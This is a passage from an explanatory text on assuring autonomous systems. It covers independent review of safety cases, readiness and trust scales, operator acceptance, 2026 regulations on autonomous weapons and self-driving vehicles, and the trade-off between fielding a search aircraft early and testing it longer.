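Independent reviewers can look for flaws that an assurance case's authors miss. Suppose one case in five has a serious flaw, and that authors checking their own work find 20% of such flaws while an outsider finds 80%. The chance of a serious flaw then falls from 20% to only about 17% if the authors find nothing, but to about 5% if the outsider finds nothing. However, the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do its job properly. As well as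 a separate employer, a reviewer needs enough time to examine a case and the authority to reject it.

The team can also keep measuring its assumptions after release. The proof about cliffs assumes that the distance estimate is wrong by at most 3 m, and the team's tests supported a claim that larger errors occur on no more than one approach in 1,000. If the aircraft makes 2,000 approaches in its first year, the team should expect no more than about two larger errors. Eight would be very strong evidence that the true rate is higher than claimed, since eight or more would occur only about 0.1% of the time if the rate were one in 1,000. The team could then ground the aircraft before it hit anything. Missed walkers are harder to count, but the team can at least record every person later found in a cell that the aircraft had reported as empty.

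Leveson's criticism is a good reason to distrust an assurance case that only the people who wrote it have examined, but a weaker reason to do without one. The Nimrod's engineers would have believed the aircraft was safe even without an assurance case, and Haddon-Cave could trace their reasoning partly because they had written it down.

### Scoring readiness and trust separately

An assurance case supports a decision at one moment, but organisations that spend years developing a system also want to track its progress. Many use the nine technology readiness levels that NASA began developing in the 1970s. Hobbs and colleagues argue that autonomous spacecraft need more than one scale, because older scales were designed on the assumption that a human with values and a sense of context would be in control. Their Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness levels, written with the US Space Force, NASA and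 the National Reconnaissance Office, have one scale for technical readiness and another for trust.

| Level | Technical readiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has identified a use for autonomy. | The designer finds the concept acceptable. |
| 2 | A proof of concept runs in a simplified simulation. | The designer can follow how the system does its task. |
| 3 | Basic functions work in a rough simulation. | A tester finds the performance acceptable and understandable. |
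| 4 | Engineers have tried a small number of scenarios. | A tester does so in several conditions, including ones that could cause errors. |
| 5 | The software runs in real time on highly realistic inputs. | An operator does so in simulation. |
| 6 | The code meets flight standards on relevant hardware. | An operator does so in a relevant environment. |
| 7 | A prototype works in its final environment or a close imitation. | An operator does so in the operational environment. |
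| 8 | The complete system has passed all formal tests. | An operator does so in several conditions, including ones known to cause errors. |
| 9 | The system has succeeded on missions in several programmes. | The whole community of operators does so in such conditions. |

The published definition of technical level 7 is probably mistaken in describing the software as early prototypes. It uses the same words as level 3, although level 6 already requires flight code.

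High trust in a system with low readiness encourages overconfidence, while low trust in a system with high readiness leads operators to neglect something useful. Automatic ground-collision avoidance was probably in the latter situation when it entered service on the F-16, because it had passed its formal tests but many pilots did not yet trust it. By the third year, it was close to level 9 on both the trust and readiness scales.

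Hobbs and colleagues require operators to evaluate a system directly for any trust level above 5. Designers and testers can establish that a system behaves as intended, but they already know how it works and do not have to depend on it during a mission. An operator may be busy with several other tasks and not know why the aircraft has turned round. Even at level 5, the operator has seen the system only in simulation, where a wrong decision does no harm.

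The top levels include conditions known to cause errors so that operators learn when not to rely on the system. Hobbs and colleagues report that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, and that their trust collapses at the first error. A coordinator who has seen only successes may therefore trust every report until the system first misses something, then stop trusting its reports altogether.

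### Whether acceptance shows that a system is trustworthy

Operators' high trust in a system is evidence that it is trustworthy only if they would have rejected a worse one. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and operators accept 90% of sound systems. If faults are easy to see, so that operators accept only 20% of faulty systems, their acceptance raises the probability that the system is sound from 50% to 82%. If faults are hidden, so that operators accept 85% of faulty systems, the probability rises only to 51%.

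F-16 pilots' acceptance of the automatic pull-up system is good evidence that it seldom pulls up unnecessarily, because they feel every pull-up. If coordinators accepted the search aircraft, that would show that its display is clear and its false alarms are tolerable, but it would show very little about how many walkers the aircraft misses. Operators can accept a system that makes serious errors. Patriot crews, for example, accepted one that could not reliably tell friendly aircraft from missiles.

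Acceptance affects correct use directly, since operators who reject a system will not use it correctly. Rejection is often more informative than acceptance, because operators may have noticed something that the testers did not. Requiring universal acceptance at level 9 therefore carries a risk. A manager who needs everyone's agreement may pressure the last few doubters to agree, and they could be the ones who have seen a real fault.

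### What authorities require in late 2026

The search aircraft would need to comply with aviation law. Armed systems and driverless cars have rules written specifically for autonomy.

| | US Directive 3000.09 | UN rules on automated driving | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies to** | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Road vehicles with automated driving systems | Self-driving vehicles on roads in Great Britain |
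| **Standard of proof** | "Sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as anticipated and that failures are rare and limited | No unreasonable safety risk | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers |
| **After release** | Monitoring, and new tests after changes | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer | Continuing regulation of the vehicle and the company responsible for it |
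| **Latest change** | President ordered an update in June 2026 | Adopted in June 2026 | Government planned full implementation for late 2027 |

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Such a test might reveal that an enemy could defeat a drone's detector by putting netting over every vehicle. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or request the operator's input if it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended.

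Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. They must approve a weapon again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks do not need these reviews, but they still need testing. This exemption seems to cover a Patriot battery in its automatic mode. If the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

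The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. It gives no figure for "acceptable" or "sufficient confidence". The required standard depends on how much harm an unintended attack could do, much as the threshold for launching the search aircraft depends on the consequences of failure.

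In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. Anyone who has to comply should therefore check for a version later than the 2023 text. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI in national security. It distinguishes reliability, which means performing without failure under given conditions, from robustness, which includes keeping up performance outside the intended conditions. The search aircraft could be highly reliable within its operating envelope and still not be robust.

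Congress may write some of these rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft would make the existing review process a legal requirement, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The House version is less specific. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's independent operational test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it would find fewer flaws.

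The UN's vehicle regulators adopted global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk (IAA Mobility, 2026). The proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also requires them to run a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to keep reporting after the vehicles are in use. Draft guidance covers how to judge whether a simulation is credible and which events to report (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

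The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the UN regulators chose the safety case over a single performance figure. A safety case can combine proofs, simulations and driving records that no single figure could summarise, but two authorities could read the same case and reach opposite decisions. The international motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the rules but describes them as a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

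The UK's standard is the easiest of the three to compare with data. The 2024 Act requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. This is stricter than Waymo's published comparison with average drivers. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, a car with 30% fewer than average would fall short, while one with 82% fewer, as Waymo reports for its taxis, would pass easily on similar roads. The government said in 2025 that it would allow pilot taxi services from spring 2026 and implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

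Both standards for road vehicles cover safety, and the UK's also covers obeying traffic law. A taxi that often stranded its passengers could in principle meet both if it always stopped somewhere safe. The American directive is different because a weapon that fails its mission can leave the people it was defending unprotected.

### Fielding early or testing for longer

The US government wants autonomous systems in service sooner. NSPM-11 directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", although it also calls for rigorous testing. In September 2026 the Secretary of Defense announced a new command for autonomous warfare, partly because the Pentagon's purchasing system was not keeping up with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). In November he set out to reform the lengthy approval processes for weapons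 that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

Supporters of early fielding can argue that people also die during delays because they lack a system that might have protected them. No test range can reproduce every trick an enemy will try, and some faults appear only in use. Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz, whom Tate quotes, wrote that the Pentagon cannot let testing become a barrier to fielding AI systems in time to be useful, although they also wanted testing to produce trust. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation found in 2017 that allowing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers would generally save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

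Opponents reply that the people who bear the risk have often not agreed to it. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" timetable for rewriting Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm while it developed, tested and fielded weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports wider concern among Democrats in Congress that the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human involvement. Early failures can also make operators reluctant to use a system for years, as unnecessary warnings did with fighter pilots.

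Tate describes a choice between fielding systems of unknown trustworthiness and giving up some of what they could do. The losses from each option depend on how quickly it would improve the system. Suppose the search aircraft succeeds on 85% of missions, which loses 0.5 per mission on average in the earlier example, and the team flies 40 missions a year. If a year of real use would teach engineers enough to raise the rate to 95%, the team would lose 20 in the first year and gain 20 in every later year. If the team instead tested with volunteers and needed two years to reach 95%, it would gain nothing in those two years and 20 a year afterwards. Both plans give the same total by the end of the second year, so testing first would be better if it took less time.

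This comparison assumes that real missions reveal the aircraft's errors. If nobody learns about the walkers it misses, the success rate will stay at 85% and the team will lose 20 walkers every year. Kalra and Groves's result is more convincing for cars partly because a crash is hard to overlook. It also applies to cars that are already somewhat safer than people, whereas flying the search aircraft at 85% is worse than leaving it on the ground.

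The team's third choice is to use the aircraft early but rely on it less, flying real searches while people on foot still check every cell. A success would be worth less, perhaps 0.5, because the ground teams might have found the walker anyway. A failure would do much less harm, perhaps 1, because nobody would cross off the walker's cell. At a success rate of 85%, the average mission would gain about 0.28 instead of losing 0.5. The team would also learn of a miss whenever someone on foot found a person in a cell the aircraft had reported as empty.

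Hobbs and colleagues describe similar steps for spacecraft. A real satellite can practise docking with a simulated one, so a mistake doesn't destroy anything. Two real satellites can then fly 50 km apart while their software behaves as if they were 1 km apart. During trials of a European rover in Chile's Atacama Desert, operators gave it more complex tasks as it performed well over several days.

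Gradual use saves no labour while people still check every cell on foot, and on an evening when every other team is busy, nobody will be available to check. The coordinator must then choose between relying fully on an aircraft that is still on probation and leaving the hillside unsearched until morning. In the earlier example, that choice lowered the threshold for launching to 70%, so an aircraft that succeeds 85% of the time should fly.
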